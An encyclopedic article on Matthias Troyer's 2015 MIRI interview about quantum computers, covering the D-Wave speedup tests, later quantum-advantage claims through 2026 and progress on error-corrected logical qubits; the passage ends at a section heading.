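# Matthias Troyer's MIRI interview on quantum computers

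## The interview of January 2015 and why MIRI asked

*Matthias Troyer on Quantum Computers* is a short interview that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced artificial intelligence, published on its blog on 7 January 2015. MIRI's executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, put four questions to Matthias Troyer, a professor of computational physics at ETH Zürich. He asked whether a 500-qubit quantum computer would exist within 20 years, which groups were likely to build one, whether D-Wave's machines already counted, and what quantum computers would do for AI.

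A quantum computer calculates with quantum states of matter or light, and it can solve some problems in far fewer steps than any known method for ordinary computers. At the time of the interview, such machines were laboratory devices with a handful of qubits. D-Wave's machines had hundreds, but whether they counted as quantum computers was hotly disputed, and Troyer's 2014 work was central to the dispute.

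### Troyer, Muehlhauser and MIRI

MIRI's introduction to the interview misleadingly describes Troyer as "known for leading the research team of the D-Wave One Computer System". D-Wave is a Canadian company that builds and sells special-purpose quantum machines. Troyer did not run its research but led a group of outside scientists who tested its machines, and Muehlhauser's first question correctly refers to these tests. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist and himself a prominent critic of D-Wave's claims, called Troyer "possibly the most evenhanded authority in this entire business" in *More “tweets”*, a blog post of early 2014.

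When Muehlhauser interviewed him, Troyer was an academic who already had ties to Microsoft, a company with a stake in quantum computing. He had come to the field through work on conventional supercomputers. In Physics Today's *Quantum computing researcher Matthias Troyer on his move from academia to industry* (2025), he says he took his doctorate at ETH in 1994 with computational work on high-temperature superconductors, then went to Tokyo, partly because Japan had the world's fastest supercomputer. There he simulated a model with 20,000 quantum spins. Microsoft invited him to join its new quantum computing programme in 2004. He declined, but one of his postdocs joined and Troyer consulted for the programme. By 2011 he was asking what commercial uses a quantum computer would have, when, he recalls, hardly anyone else was. He moved to Microsoft in 2016, and in 2025 he was a corporate vice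 president there, in charge of the architecture, applications and software of its quantum systems.

MIRI was founded in 2000 and was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until early 2013. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser describes a shift that year from public outreach to research. He ran the organisation from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In the month of the Troyer interview, MIRI's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015) gave its research focus as the "superintelligence control problem" (how people could keep control of a machine far more capable than they are), which is not closely related to quantum physics.

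### Qubits, annealers and speedup

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit, its quantum counterpart, can also be in a superposition, a state that has a weight for each value but yields only one of them when measured. Any contact with the surroundings tends to destroy a superposition. Physicists call this decoherence, and it happens in every real device.

The word "qubit" has two meanings. A physical qubit is a single piece of hardware, such as one ion or one superconducting circuit, with its own error rate. Engineers encode a logical qubit in many physical ones so that the machine can find and correct errors as they happen. Aaronson compares this to a secret spread across many particles, so that one in a hundred can leak its part without giving the secret away. Troyer estimated that each logical qubit requires hundreds to thousands of physical ones. Adding physical qubits makes the logical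 qubit more reliable only if the physical error rate is below a limit called the error threshold.

Muehlhauser asked about 500 qubits without saying whether he meant physical or logical ones. Troyer took him to mean logical qubits, which would require half a million physical qubits at a thousand physical qubits each.

A universal quantum computer can run any quantum algorithm. D-Wave's machines cannot. They are quantum annealers, devices for one kind of problem, which is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of many two-valued variables. In the standard form each variable $s_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the user sets the numbers $J_{ij}$ and $h_i$, and the machine looks for the arrangement that makes

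$$E=\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i$$

as small as possible. With 500 variables there are $2^{500}$ arrangements, so trying them all is hopeless. Many practical puzzles of scheduling and allocation can take this form, which is the commercial case for such a device.

A quantum machine may be faster than a classical computer only because it has newer or more expensive hardware, or because the classical computer ran a poor program. Troyer therefore used a stricter definition, under which a machine has quantum speedup if it outperforms any classical device by a ratio that keeps growing as the problems get larger. A machine that was a thousand times faster at every problem size would be useful but would not show quantum speedup in this sense.

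### The four questions

Muehlhauser first asked for a "subjective probability" that a 500-qubit machine that was "uncontroversially a quantum computer" would exist within 20 years. Troyer gave no figure but said he was "very confident" that it would. He reasoned from the order in which engineers would have to build it, starting with one stable logical qubit, then two coupled together, then many.

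When asked which groups would matter, Troyer listed three technologies instead: superconducting qubits, ion traps and topological qubits. Superconducting qubits are electrical circuits kept close to absolute zero, and ion traps use electric fields to hold charged atoms in place. Topological qubits were the least developed of the three. Researchers hoped to store information in a collective state of a material, where a local disturbance could not easily affect it. Microsoft had also chosen this approach. Aaronson's *Microsoft*, a report from a company event where he and Troyer gave a joint interview with Microsoft's Krysta Svore, describes a whole research group in Santa Barbara that pursued topological qubits. Troyer may well have picked them on the merits, but a reader of the interview could not have known of the Microsoft connection.

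MIRI's third question was whether people who had examined D-Wave's machines considered them "true" quantum computers. Troyer replied that it depends on what the term means. He said that nobody had claimed the machines were universal, and that they do use quantum effects, but so do the transistors in a PC. Since he and his co-authors had found no evidence of quantum speedup, he said one could argue that the device "may effectively be a classical device".

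The last topic was AI. Muehlhauser pointed to a 2013 paper by Aïmeur and colleagues, who hoped to speed up some machine learning methods with variants of Grover's algorithm, a quantum algorithm that searches $N$ items in roughly $\sqrt{N}$ steps. Troyer had not read it. He expected quantum machine learning to be most useful for data from quantum experiments and doubted it would help much with classical data, which a quantum computer must first read in like any other computer.

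Muehlhauser did not ask about some obvious topics, such as chemistry and materials, although Troyer had been thinking about applications for more than three years. He also did not ask about code-breaking, the best-known threat from quantum computers, but he had already asked someone else about it. Shor's algorithm, from the mid-1990s, would let a large quantum computer factor big numbers and so break much of the encryption in common use.

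### Ronald de Wolf's answer to the same question

Muehlhauser interviewed Ronald de Wolf, a theoretical computer scientist at the Dutch research institute CWI and the University of Amsterdam, in February 2014 at Aaronson's suggestion. In MIRI's *Ronald de Wolf on Quantum Computing*, Muehlhauser asks the same forecasting question, word for word, that Troyer was later asked. De Wolf's reply helps explain the question's odd phrasing, because he mentions that Muehlhauser had referred him to a recent paper that cast doubt on D-Wave. The company's second model already had about 500 qubits, so without the word "uncontroversially", a D-Wave customer could have said that the forecast had already come true.

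De Wolf put the probability at "greater than 2/3". He was half joking about the number, which he took from his own field: by convention, theorists accept a randomised algorithm if it gives the right answer at least two times in three. His reasoning was more serious. He saw three ways things could go:

1. Someone builds a large quantum computer.
2. Physicists discover a fundamental problem with quantum mechanics, which would be a sensation in itself.
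3. Experimenters muddle along without much progress until they or their funders give up.

He thought the first was the most plausible. He knew of no fundamental obstacle, and the threshold theorem guarantees that a quantum computer can work despite moderate noise.

This argument by elimination doesn't establish the timing. Nothing in the three scenarios favours 20 years over 50, and none of them easily fits a machine that arrives late, after decades of steady work. For the timing, de Wolf relied on his impression that experimenters were making "slow but sure progress", which he acknowledged was "partly based on hearsay" because he is not a physicist. Troyer instead assumed there was no fundamental obstacle and estimated how long the stages of construction would take, so later readers can check his forecast stage by stage instead of waiting for 2035.

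Aaronson's reaction shows how little the elimination argument settles about dates. He agreed with de Wolf on the general principles but, when a reader of his blog pressed him, gave the same event a probability of 1/8. He admitted that this was partly strategy, as he would rather be pleasantly surprised than disappointed, but he also gave only even odds of a scalable quantum computer within 100 years. Troyer's "very confident" sounds like the most optimistic of the three answers, though it is hard to be sure without a number.

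De Wolf thought it "a wise precaution" to replace vulnerable encryption within about 20 years, and to start immediately for sensitive data. He said security services were probably already storing encrypted messages to read when a quantum computer arrives.

### Why MIRI asked

Muehlhauser does not say in the interview why he asked Troyer these questions. MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) gives his reasons for interviewing experts in general. He wanted to test MIRI's assumptions against people who might disagree with them, to learn things that bear on strategy, and to get to know researchers who might one day contribute. Each interview also took only a few hours of staff time, compared with 10 to 60 hours for an in-depth analysis post. MIRI had published 16 interviews in the second half of 2013, and he planned four or more a month for 2014. Troyer's interview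 was one of a long series, so it does not imply a research programme.

Muehlhauser did not expect much from any single interview. He counted the arrival date of AI among the quantities he most wanted to estimate, and he warned that it might take ten PhD theses' worth of work to find evidence that shifted the odds on such a question by a factor of two. One small shift he did credit to an interview concerned Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips.

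Computing power mattered because many forecasts of AI depended on it. A month after the Troyer interview, in *How AI timelines are estimated*, Katja Grace (2015) reviewed the published analyses she could find. In about half of them, the forecaster estimated how much computation a brain does, then projected the falling cost of computing to see when a machine could match it. Anyone who forecasts that way needs to know whether the cost will keep falling as projected. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Muehlhauser and Rieber (2014) examined the futurist Ray Kurzweil's claim that every aspect of information technology grows exponentially.

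Muehlhauser raised the same concern with hardware specialists. In MIRI's *Mike Frank on reversible computing* (2014), he began with long-term computing forecasts and asked about a physical barrier to them, the Landauer limit. This limit is the minimum heat a computer must give off each time it erases a bit. Frank, an engineer, thought machines that avoid erasing bits could probably get below the limit, but he called building them one of the hardest engineering challenges of the time.

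The link to AI is more explicit in MIRI's *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014). Muehlhauser asked DeBenedictis, of Sandia National Laboratories, about "computations per dollar", and DeBenedictis noted that the page linked in the question was about computers as a platform for strong AI. He predicted that top supercomputers would deliver about 100 times more arithmetic per dollar by 2030, rather than the roughly 1,000 times expected from Moore's law. Hardware specialised for AI might still reach 1,000 times or more. He also listed ten routes to cheaper computing after 2020, from better parallel programming to brain-like chips, but did not include quantum computers.

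It is reasonable to infer that Muehlhauser asked Troyer about machine learning because he saw quantum computing as one more thing that might change the trend in computing progress. If quantum hardware sped up learning on ordinary data, forecasts that extrapolate from classical chips would give dates that are too late. The inference is uncertain, because he didn't ask Troyer about cost, the measure he had pressed DeBenedictis on, and he never asked in the de Wolf interview what quantum computers would do for AI.

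Muehlhauser's questions to de Wolf suggest a second interest, which he explained himself. Quantum computing researchers had spent decades designing algorithms and error correction for machines that nobody could yet build. Muehlhauser called this "exploratory engineering" and likened it to the study of spaceflight before Sputnik. He wanted to know how people in such a field decide what to work on, because MIRI aimed to do long-term research that was "more speculative than quantum computing". That year, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced an article on exploratory engineering in AI that he had written with Bill Hibbard. Both worried that the usual methods of AI safety engineering, formal proof and testing, apply only to systems that already exist.

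De Wolf answered that theorists mostly ignore the hardware. They take a problem that computer scientists already understand well, assume ideal qubits, and either find a quantum shortcut or prove that there is none. This works because large quantum computers of different designs could all simulate one another with moderate overhead, so the details of the design matter little. But when a machine has only a few dozen or a few hundred qubits, every algorithm has to fit its particular design. De Wolf concluded, unusually for a forecaster, that his field could predict the power of quantum computers better for the distant future than for the next few years.

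## The D-Wave tests and the search for a quantum speedup, 2011 to 2026

Troyer's doubts about D-Wave came from tests on two of its machines. The D-Wave One, from 2011, had 128 qubits, 108 of which worked on the chip he and his colleagues tested. Its successor, the D-Wave Two, had 512. Both were quantum annealers, and the dispute over how quantum they were depends on how annealing works.

### How a quantum annealer works

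The name "annealing" comes from metalworking. Metal that cools slowly settles into a low-energy arrangement of its atoms. Simulated annealing, a standard program for ordinary computers, imitates this process. It starts with random values for the variables and tries flipping them one at a time. At a high simulated temperature, it accepts many flips that raise the energy, so it can leave a poor arrangement. As the temperature falls, it accepts fewer.

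A quantum annealer uses a magnetic field where the classical program uses heat. Physicists call the field transverse because it points at right angles to the direction that encodes $+1$ and $-1$. A strong transverse field puts every qubit into an equal superposition of its two values, so the machine starts with the same weight on all $2^N$ arrangements. It then lowers the field while it raises the couplings that encode the user's problem. At time $t$ the total energy is

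$$H(t)=-A(t)\sum_i\sigma_i^x+B(t)\,E,$$

where $\sigma_i^x$ describes the effect of the transverse field on qubit $i$, and $E$ is the energy that the user wants to minimise. $A$ falls to zero and $B$ rises from zero, so at the end only the user's problem is left, and the machine reads out each qubit as $+1$ or $-1$.

A perfectly isolated machine at absolute zero would finish in the lowest-energy arrangement if it made the change slowly enough. For hard problems, the time required can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Real chips are also slightly warm and noisy. Users therefore run the machine many times, briefly, and keep the best result. The hope for an advantage rests on tunnelling, in which a quantum system passes through an energy barrier that a classical one would have to climb.

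### Three papers and Troyer's answer

When Muehlhauser asked whether D-Wave had a true quantum computer, Troyer referred to three earlier papers. The first, which he co-authored, was *Quantum annealing with more than one hundred qubits* (Boixo, Rønnow and colleagues, 2013). The team ran 1,000 random problems with 108 variables on the D-Wave One, 1,000 times each, and counted how often the machine found the lowest energy. It solved some problems almost every time and others almost never, with few in between. Simulated annealing did not produce this split, but it did appear with a simulated quantum annealer, a program that imitates quantum annealing on an ordinary computer. The problems that were easy or hard for this program were mostly the same ones that were easy or hard for the D-Wave One. Its results matched the machine's nearly as well as the machine's own results matched each other when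 the team encoded the same problems differently.

The second paper was about entanglement, a correlation between qubits that separate descriptions of each qubit cannot capture. In *Entanglement in a quantum annealing processor* (2014), Lanting, Przybysz and colleagues, most of them D-Wave staff, isolated a group of eight qubits on a chip and used another qubit as a probe to measure the group's energy levels partway through an anneal. They concluded that groups of two and eight qubits became entangled. The evidence was indirect and relied on the assumption that quantum equations described the chip. In *Reexamination of the evidence for entanglement in a quantum annealer* (2015), Albash, Hen and Spedalieri tested that assumption against rival models. A classical model and simulated quantum annealing both failed to reproduce the measurements, while a quantum description of the chip and its surroundings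 succeeded.

Troyer's third paper, *How "Quantum" is the D-Wave Machine?* by Shin, Smith and colleagues (2014), weakened his own group's evidence. It modelled each qubit as a small classical magnet that responds to the transverse field, its neighbours and random disturbances from heat. On the published 108-qubit data, the model's success rates had a correlation of 0.91 with the machine's, slightly higher than the simulated quantum annealer had achieved. Troyer himself suggested comparing the model with the simulated quantum annealer, and that correlation was about 0.99. The chip's wiring may explain the result. Its qubits are in 16 tightly connected clusters that each tend to act as a block, so a problem with 108 variables behaves more like one with 16.

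Vinci and colleagues then proposed problems on which the machine and the magnet model behaved differently. Shin's group responded in *Comment on "Distinguishing Classical and Quantum Models for the D-Wave Device"* (2014), reporting that the model matched the machine again once they included errors in the chip's controls. Such exchanges can continue indefinitely because researchers can always try another classical model.

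Troyer told MIRI that if D-Wave's machine showed a speedup on some class of problems, "nobody would argue about the quantum nature of the device". The absence of a speedup would not prove the machine classical, because even a thoroughly quantum machine will show none on problems that classical programs handle well. Troyer's wording allowed for this, since he said that one could call the device effectively classical "from a computational point of view".

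### Five kinds of speedup

Muehlhauser's question had quoted the paper in which Troyer and his co-authors set out this test, Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014), *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*. If a classical computer needs time $C(N)$ for a problem of size $N$ and a quantum device needs $Q(N)$, the speedup is

$$S(N)=\frac{C(N)}{Q(N)}.$$

What matters is whether $S$ keeps growing with $N$. (A device can pass this test and still be slower at every practical size, a difficulty to which Troyer returned in 2023.) The answer depends on which classical program supplies $C(N)$, so the paper distinguishes five kinds of speedup:

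- A provable speedup comes with a proof that no classical algorithm can match the quantum one. The usual example is Grover's search.
- A strong speedup is an advantage over the best possible classical algorithm, whether or not anyone has found it.
- A quantum speedup, with no adjective, is an advantage over the best classical algorithm available. Shor's factoring algorithm qualifies, although nobody has proved that fast classical factoring is impossible.
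- A potential speedup is an advantage over one particular classical algorithm, or a set of them.
- A limited speedup is an advantage over classical programs that take the same approach, such as simulated annealing in the case of a quantum annealer.

Which algorithm is the "best available" depends on who is asking and when. Rønnow and colleagues remark in a note that an intelligence agency might have a secret fast factoring algorithm, though this seems unlikely.

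Their own experiment looked for a limited speedup over simulated annealing. A machine that scales no better than simulated annealing can't have a speedup over the best available algorithm either, because simulated annealing is itself one of the available algorithms.

### The test on 503 qubits

The team used a D-Wave Two with 503 working qubits and gave it random spin-glass problems. A spin glass is a magnetic system whose couplings conflict, so no arrangement satisfies all of them. In the simplest problems, every coupling was $+1$ or $-1$. Others used more finely graded couplings, which made them harder but also more vulnerable to the chip's calibration errors of about 5%.

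A single run finds the lowest energy with some probability $s$, so $R$ runs all fail with probability $(1-s)^R$. To succeed at least once with probability $p$, the machine needs

$$R=\frac{\log(1-p)}{\log(1-s)}$$

runs, rounded up. With $s=0.1$ and $p=0.99$ the formula gives 43.7, so 44 runs. At 20 microseconds each, they take 880 microseconds. If $s$ is only 0.001, the machine needs 4,603 runs and about 92 milliseconds.

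Two effects can make an ordinary machine look as if it had a quantum speedup. One is parallel hardware. A problem with $N$ variables occupies $N$ qubits, which all work at once, while a conventional processor has the same hardware for every problem. Rønnow and colleagues therefore compared D-Wave's machine with an imaginary classical annealer that also gains hardware in proportion to $N$. This divides the classical time by $N$:

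$$S(N)\propto\frac{T_{\mathrm{SA}}(N)}{T_{\mathrm{DW}}(N)}\cdot\frac{1}{N},$$

where $T_{\mathrm{SA}}$ is the time for simulated annealing on one processor and $T_{\mathrm{DW}}$ the time for D-Wave's machine. Another way to see it is that a 50-variable problem leaves nine tenths of the chip idle, when the chip could be running ten copies at once.

The second effect arises because the D-Wave Two could not make a run shorter than 20 microseconds, which was longer than ideal at every size the team tested. If a small problem needs 2 microseconds and a large one needs 200, the time needed grows a hundredfold. But the machine spends 20 microseconds on the small problem, so the measured time grows only tenfold. The machine seems to scale better than it does because its runs on small problems are too long. Rønnow and colleagues produced the same illusion with two classical programs. At a fixed, overlong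 setting, simulated quantum annealing seemed to gain on simulated annealing as the problems grew, but it fell behind when they used the best setting for each size.

Although this bias favours D-Wave, the machine showed no speedup over the whole set of problems. In nearly every comparison, $S$ rose at first and then fell as the problems grew. On individual problems with 503 variables, counting only annealing time, the machine was sometimes up to 10 times faster than simulated annealing and in many cases at least 100 times slower. For some of the $\pm1$ problems $S$ seemed to grow, but the fixed run time might have caused that, so the team called the result for subsets inconclusive. An earlier test, by McGeoch and Wang in 2013, had produced much more favourable results for D-Wave. Rønnow and colleagues attributed the difference to that test's use of general-purpose optimisation software on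 a single processor core as the competition. The Rønnow team had used highly tuned code on a whole processor.

They cautioned that the result came from one class of problems, which might not resemble practical ones, and from one noisy device. Annealing might offer no advantage on these problems, or noise and calibration errors might have hidden one. Nobody knew whether even a perfect quantum annealer could beat classical computers. Troyer's "so far" in the interview reflects this uncertainty.

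### Later claims in optimisation

Google's test of the next model, the D-Wave 2X, produced a much more striking result. In *What is the Computational Value of Finite Range Tunneling?*, Denchev, Boixo and colleagues (2015) designed problems with tall, thin energy barriers that eight qubits had to cross together. At 945 variables, the machine was about 180 million times faster than simulated annealing on one processor core. Mandrà, Zhu and colleagues (2016) surveyed competing classical methods on the same problems in *Strengths and weaknesses of weak-strong cluster problems*, and noted that the machine's times also grew considerably more slowly with problem size than simulated annealing's.

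That is at most a limited speedup, and only over simulated annealing, which the problems were designed to make difficult. A simulated quantum annealer scaled about as well as the machine, though it was up to 100 million times slower at a given size. Google's runs also had the 20-microsecond minimum, which was again too long. Denchev and colleagues ruled out any claim of quantum speedup, because other classical programs solved most problems of this type much faster than the machine did.

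In *Demonstration of a scaling advantage for a quantum annealer over simulated annealing*, Tameem Albash and Lidar (2017) constructed problems for which they could verify the best setting, which removed the doubt about run times. D-Wave's machine scaled better than simulated annealing, with 95% confidence. This established a limited speedup under the 2014 rules. But simulated quantum annealing, which needs no quantum hardware, scaled better still.

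Munoz Bauza and Lidar (2024) made a more ambitious claim in *Scaling Advantage in Approximate Optimization with Quantum Annealing*, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2025. They no longer required the machine to find the best arrangement, only one whose energy was within a set percentage of the lowest possible. They encoded each variable in three qubits, with a fourth to hold them together, and took a majority vote. They called these units logical qubits, although the scheme gives much weaker protection than the error correction Troyer had in mind for a universal machine. With a tolerance of 1%, the machine's time grew as $N^{1.69}$, compared with $N^{1.93}$ for the best classical competitor they knew of, so doubling the problem size multiplied the time by about 3.2 instead of 3.8.

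Munoz Bauza and Lidar corrected for idle qubits and left out sizes at which the minimum run time might have distorted the result. They claimed a quantum speedup in the paper's third sense, over the best available algorithm. Pawłowski, Tarasiuk and colleagues (2025) challenged the "best available" part of that claim in *Toward quantum scaling advantage in approximate optimization*. They ran the same problems on a graphics processor with a different classical method, simulated bifurcation, and got scaling as good or better. They also extended the classical runs to about 38,000 variables and found that the original problems, with at most 1,322, were too small to show the long-run trend. This leaves a potential speedup over the one classical program in the original comparison.

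Pawłowski and colleagues found one promising case, three-dimensional spin glasses, where D-Wave's machine scaled better than their program if they counted only annealing time. The advantage vanished once they included programming and readout. Troyer's group had also counted only annealing time, arguing that it dominates for large problems. That argument is harder to defend when an anneal lasts nanoseconds and reading out one result can take up to 200 microseconds.

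Tests on more practical problems have been less encouraging. *Beyond Quantum Advantage* (2026) looks at how to schedule a car paint line with as few colour changes as possible. D-Wave's newest model, the Advantage2, was competitive on small cases, but its results were best at 40 cars and then got worse. In *A framework for quantum advantage* (2025), Lanes, Beji and colleagues, who work for the hardware companies IBM and Pasqal, expect no general quantum speedup for most optimisation problems, though they think quantum methods may find better solutions in particular cases.

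### D-Wave's simulation claim

D-Wave's strongest claim is about physics rather than optimisation. In *Computational supremacy in quantum simulation*, King, Nocera and colleagues (2024) used the Advantage2 to simulate how a quantum magnet behaves when the fields acting on it change within nanoseconds, which is close to what an annealer normally does. Where classical computers could calculate the answer, the machine's results matched it. For larger magnets, King and colleagues concluded that no known classical method could match the machine's accuracy in a reasonable time. *Science* published the paper in 2025 under a milder title, *Beyond-classical computation in quantum simulation*.

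If the claim held, it would be a quantum speedup over the best available algorithms. But the evidence was a comparison with a few classical methods, which supports only a potential speedup. Rønnow and colleagues had used the simulation of quantum systems as their example of one.

Two replies using classical simulation came out in March 2025. Tindall, Mello and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of disordered quantum systems with two- and three-dimensional tensor networks*, stored the quantum state in a compact form that follows the layout of the magnet. According to a review, *Quantum Advantage* (2026), the computation their method needs grows only in proportion to the number of qubits for a fixed annealing time, and they simulated systems of more than 300 qubits. Mauron and Carleo (2025), in *Challenging the Quantum Advantage Frontier with Large-Scale Classical Simulations of Annealing Dynamics*,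 used a different method and kept errors below 7% for up to 128 qubits on one type of lattice.

D-Wave conceded part of the point. King, Nocera and Amin (2025), in their *Comment on* Tindall's paper, called the work a significant improvement in classical methods, with lower errors than the quantum machine in some cases, but objected that their own experiment had covered a wider range of problems. The objection was fair because the tensor networks did not extend easily to the most densely connected of the four lattice types.

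By September 2026 that defence was weaker. Wiersema, who also co-wrote D-Wave's *Science* paper, roughly matched the machine's accuracy on all four lattices, at the sizes for which reliable reference data exist, in *Numerical simulation of D-Wave's quantum advantage experiment with time-dependent variational Monte Carlo* (2026). The new simulation also agreed closely with the machine on a densely connected 72-qubit problem, but it had trouble with the larger cases on one of the three-dimensional lattices. D-Wave may still be ahead on the largest and most difficult systems, but nobody has a full set of exact answers for those systems to check either method against.

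### IBM's claim of July 2026

Researchers have had similar disputes about universal machines. In 2019, Google's 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to sample the output of a random quantum circuit, a task estimated to take 10,000 years on a classical computer. Classical programs eventually did it faster than the processor had. Hangleiter (2026) still argues, in *Has quantum advantage been achieved?*, that it has, because nobody has simulated the later, larger experiments on up to 98 qubits. That would be a quantum speedup over the best available classical algorithms, on a task that Hangleiter calls nearly useless. Fewer than half of the researchers in his informal poll agreed that quantum advantage had been achieved. One difficulty is that nobody can compute the correct output of the hardest circuits, so experimenters have to estimate the quality of their results from easier ones.

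IBM and the University of Chicago tried to solve this problem. Their circuits consist mostly of Clifford gates, operations that ordinary computers can simulate efficiently. Extra qubits check for errors, and the experimenters keep only the runs that pass every check. To make the circuit hard to simulate, they add T gates, which are not Clifford gates, at places where these gates do not disturb the checks. On 30 July 2026 the two institutions announced that a circuit with 70 qubits and 468 T gates, which ran in about 15 minutes, met the criteria for quantum advantage. They said the field was "firmly in the quantum advantage era".

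By the 2014 definitions, this too was a claim of quantum speedup over the best available algorithms, though it was based on single circuits and estimated classical run times, without a measured $S(N)$. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first circuit had its qubits in a line, and that other researchers soon used the open ends to compute the exact probabilities of all its published samples. The experimenters then arranged 64 qubits in a ring, with 314 T gates. Qiu and colleagues sampled that circuit in 864 seconds on eight graphics processors, compared with 870 seconds on IBM's hardware. Fidelity measures closeness to the ideal result on a scale from 0 to 1, and they could guarantee at least 0.908, compared with 0.349 for the hardware. They also sampled an earlier 70-qubit circuit without T gates, for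 which the experimenters had estimated classical run times of up to $10^{25}$ seconds.

Rønnow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a potential speedup "might be short-lived if a better classical algorithm is found". In this case, the error checks made a better algorithm easier to find. T gates can go only where the checks would miss an error, and good checks leave few such places early in a circuit. In the 64-qubit circuit, only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of 73 layers, and late T gates make a circuit only slightly harder to simulate classically.

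Larger circuits may still be out of reach. For circuits without T gates, the memory Qiu's method needs rises from 256 gibibytes at 70 qubits to 256 tebibytes at 90. Qiu and colleagues expect the method to become impractical on clusters of graphics processors between 80 and 90 qubits.

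## The forecast of a 500-qubit computer, 2015 to 2026

IBM kept only the runs of its 70-qubit circuit that passed every error check. This works for short computations, but the number of attempts needed to get an error-free run grows exponentially with the length of the computation. Long computations need error-corrected qubits, which are the kind Troyer's forecast was about.

In the MIRI interview, Troyer divided the work into three steps. The first and hardest was to make one long-lived logical qubit out of hundreds or thousands of physical ones. He was confident that this would happen within 5 to 10 years, or between January 2020 and January 2025. He said that coupling two logical qubits would happen "on the same time scale", and that, given enough money and effort, a computer with 500 would follow less than ten years after the first logical qubit. The deadline for the whole forecast is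 therefore January 2035.

A forecast of 500 physical qubits would have been much easier to meet. Microsoft and Atom Computing are building Magne, a machine for use in Copenhagen with more than 1,200 physical qubits. Paetznick and Reichardt, in *From research to product engineering*, expect it to come online early in 2027. Troyer writes in *Microsoft’s application of error correction to trapped-ion qubits published in Nature* that it should have 50 logical qubits. Magne would therefore have more than twice Muehlhauser's 500 in physical qubits, but a tenth of that number in logical qubits.

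### How error correction works

An ordinary computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. The vote gives the wrong answer if two copies flip. Five copies can tolerate two flips, but five copies also have more chances to flip, which is why error correction has a threshold.

A quantum computer can't copy an unknown state, and it would destroy a superposition by measuring it. It has to look for errors indirectly, in repeated rounds:

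1. Syndrome measurement: extra qubits interact with small groups of the data qubits, which hold the information. The machine then measures only the extra qubits. In the simplest case, each result shows whether the number of 1s in a group is even or odd, but not the value of any single qubit. The full set of results is the syndrome.
2. Decoding: an ordinary computer works out which errors most probably produced that syndrome.
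3. Correction: the machine reverses those errors, or its software keeps a record of them and adjusts the final answer.

The strength of a code depends on its distance $d$, the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical state without affecting any check. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors. At distance 4 it can correct one error and detect two, and at distance 2 it can detect one error but correct none. For odd $d$, at least $(d+1)/2$ errors have to coincide before the decoder gets the answer wrong, so the logical error rate $\varepsilon_d$ follows approximately

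$$\varepsilon_d\propto\left(\frac{p}{p_{\mathrm{th}}}\right)^{(d+1)/2},$$

where $p$ is the physical error rate and $p_{\mathrm{th}}$ the threshold. Each increase of $d$ by two divides the logical error rate by $\Lambda=p_{\mathrm{th}}/p$. Hardware at half the threshold gains a factor of 2 per step, and hardware at a tenth of it gains a factor of 10.

The error-correcting codes of the 1990s had thresholds of about 0.01%, far below the error rates of any hardware of the time. The surface code, which arranges data and measurement qubits in two overlapping grids, had raised the threshold to around 1% by 2006, according to Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold*. Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues (2012) estimated that the surface code needs 1,000 to 10,000 physical qubits for each reasonably reliable logical qubit, so Troyer's figure of "hundreds to thousands" was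 slightly optimistic for its time.

### One logical qubit

The first clear demonstration came in August 2024, five months before the end of Troyer's window. In *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold*, Google Quantum AI and collaborators (2024) ran surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a superconducting chip. The largest used 101 qubits: 49 for data, 48 for measurement and 4 to remove leakage, in which a qubit enters a state that is neither 0 nor 1. Each step up in distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, to 0.143% per round at distance 7. The logical qubit lasted 291 microseconds, compared with 119 for its best physical qubit. *Nature* published the work in 2025.

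Troyer had asked for a qubit that is "long term stable", and 291 microseconds is only about 265 rounds of error correction. The team also decoded the distance-7 results afterwards and performed no logical operations, as *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) points out. (They did decode a distance-5 code in real time for up to a million rounds.) But Troyer's argument depended mainly on physical qubits becoming good enough that adding more of them helps. Google showed this with fewer physical qubits than he had expected.

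A much better logical qubit followed in October 2026. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used Helios, a machine built by the company Quantinuum that holds 98 barium ions as qubits. Their colour code needs $(3d^2+1)/4$ data qubits, or 73 qubits in all at distance 7, where a surface code needs 97. It suits ion traps because the machine can bring any two ions together. They stored a logical state for 20 rounds at a time and counted how often it came out wrong:

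| Distance | Qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 in a million |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 in a million |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 in a million |

Each step in distance reduced the logical error rate about twelvefold. At distance 7, the rate was nearly 300 times lower than Google's. Some of the gain came from controlling leakage, in which an ion leaves the two energy levels that encode 0 and 1. A barium ion has six other levels close to those two, and an ion that slips into one of the six can spoil every gate it takes part in. Laser pulses that push such ions back reduced the logical error rate fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5.

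With only three failures, the true rate at distance 7 could easily be between 3 and 9 in a million. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, gives it as 0.0005%, which is the rate for a single round; about 0.01% of the 20-round runs failed. Quantinuum also decoded offline, and two neural-network decoders fast enough to keep up with the machine achieved only seven- or eightfold suppression.

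The neural networks take a few tenths of a millisecond per round, about a tenth of the time the ion hardware takes, so a round must last several milliseconds, thousands of times longer than Google's 1.1 microseconds. But if the error rate stayed constant, the logical qubit would last around 200,000 rounds, or more than ten minutes. If "long term stable" means something like this, the first step in Troyer's forecast came nearly two years late.

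### From two logical qubits to 94

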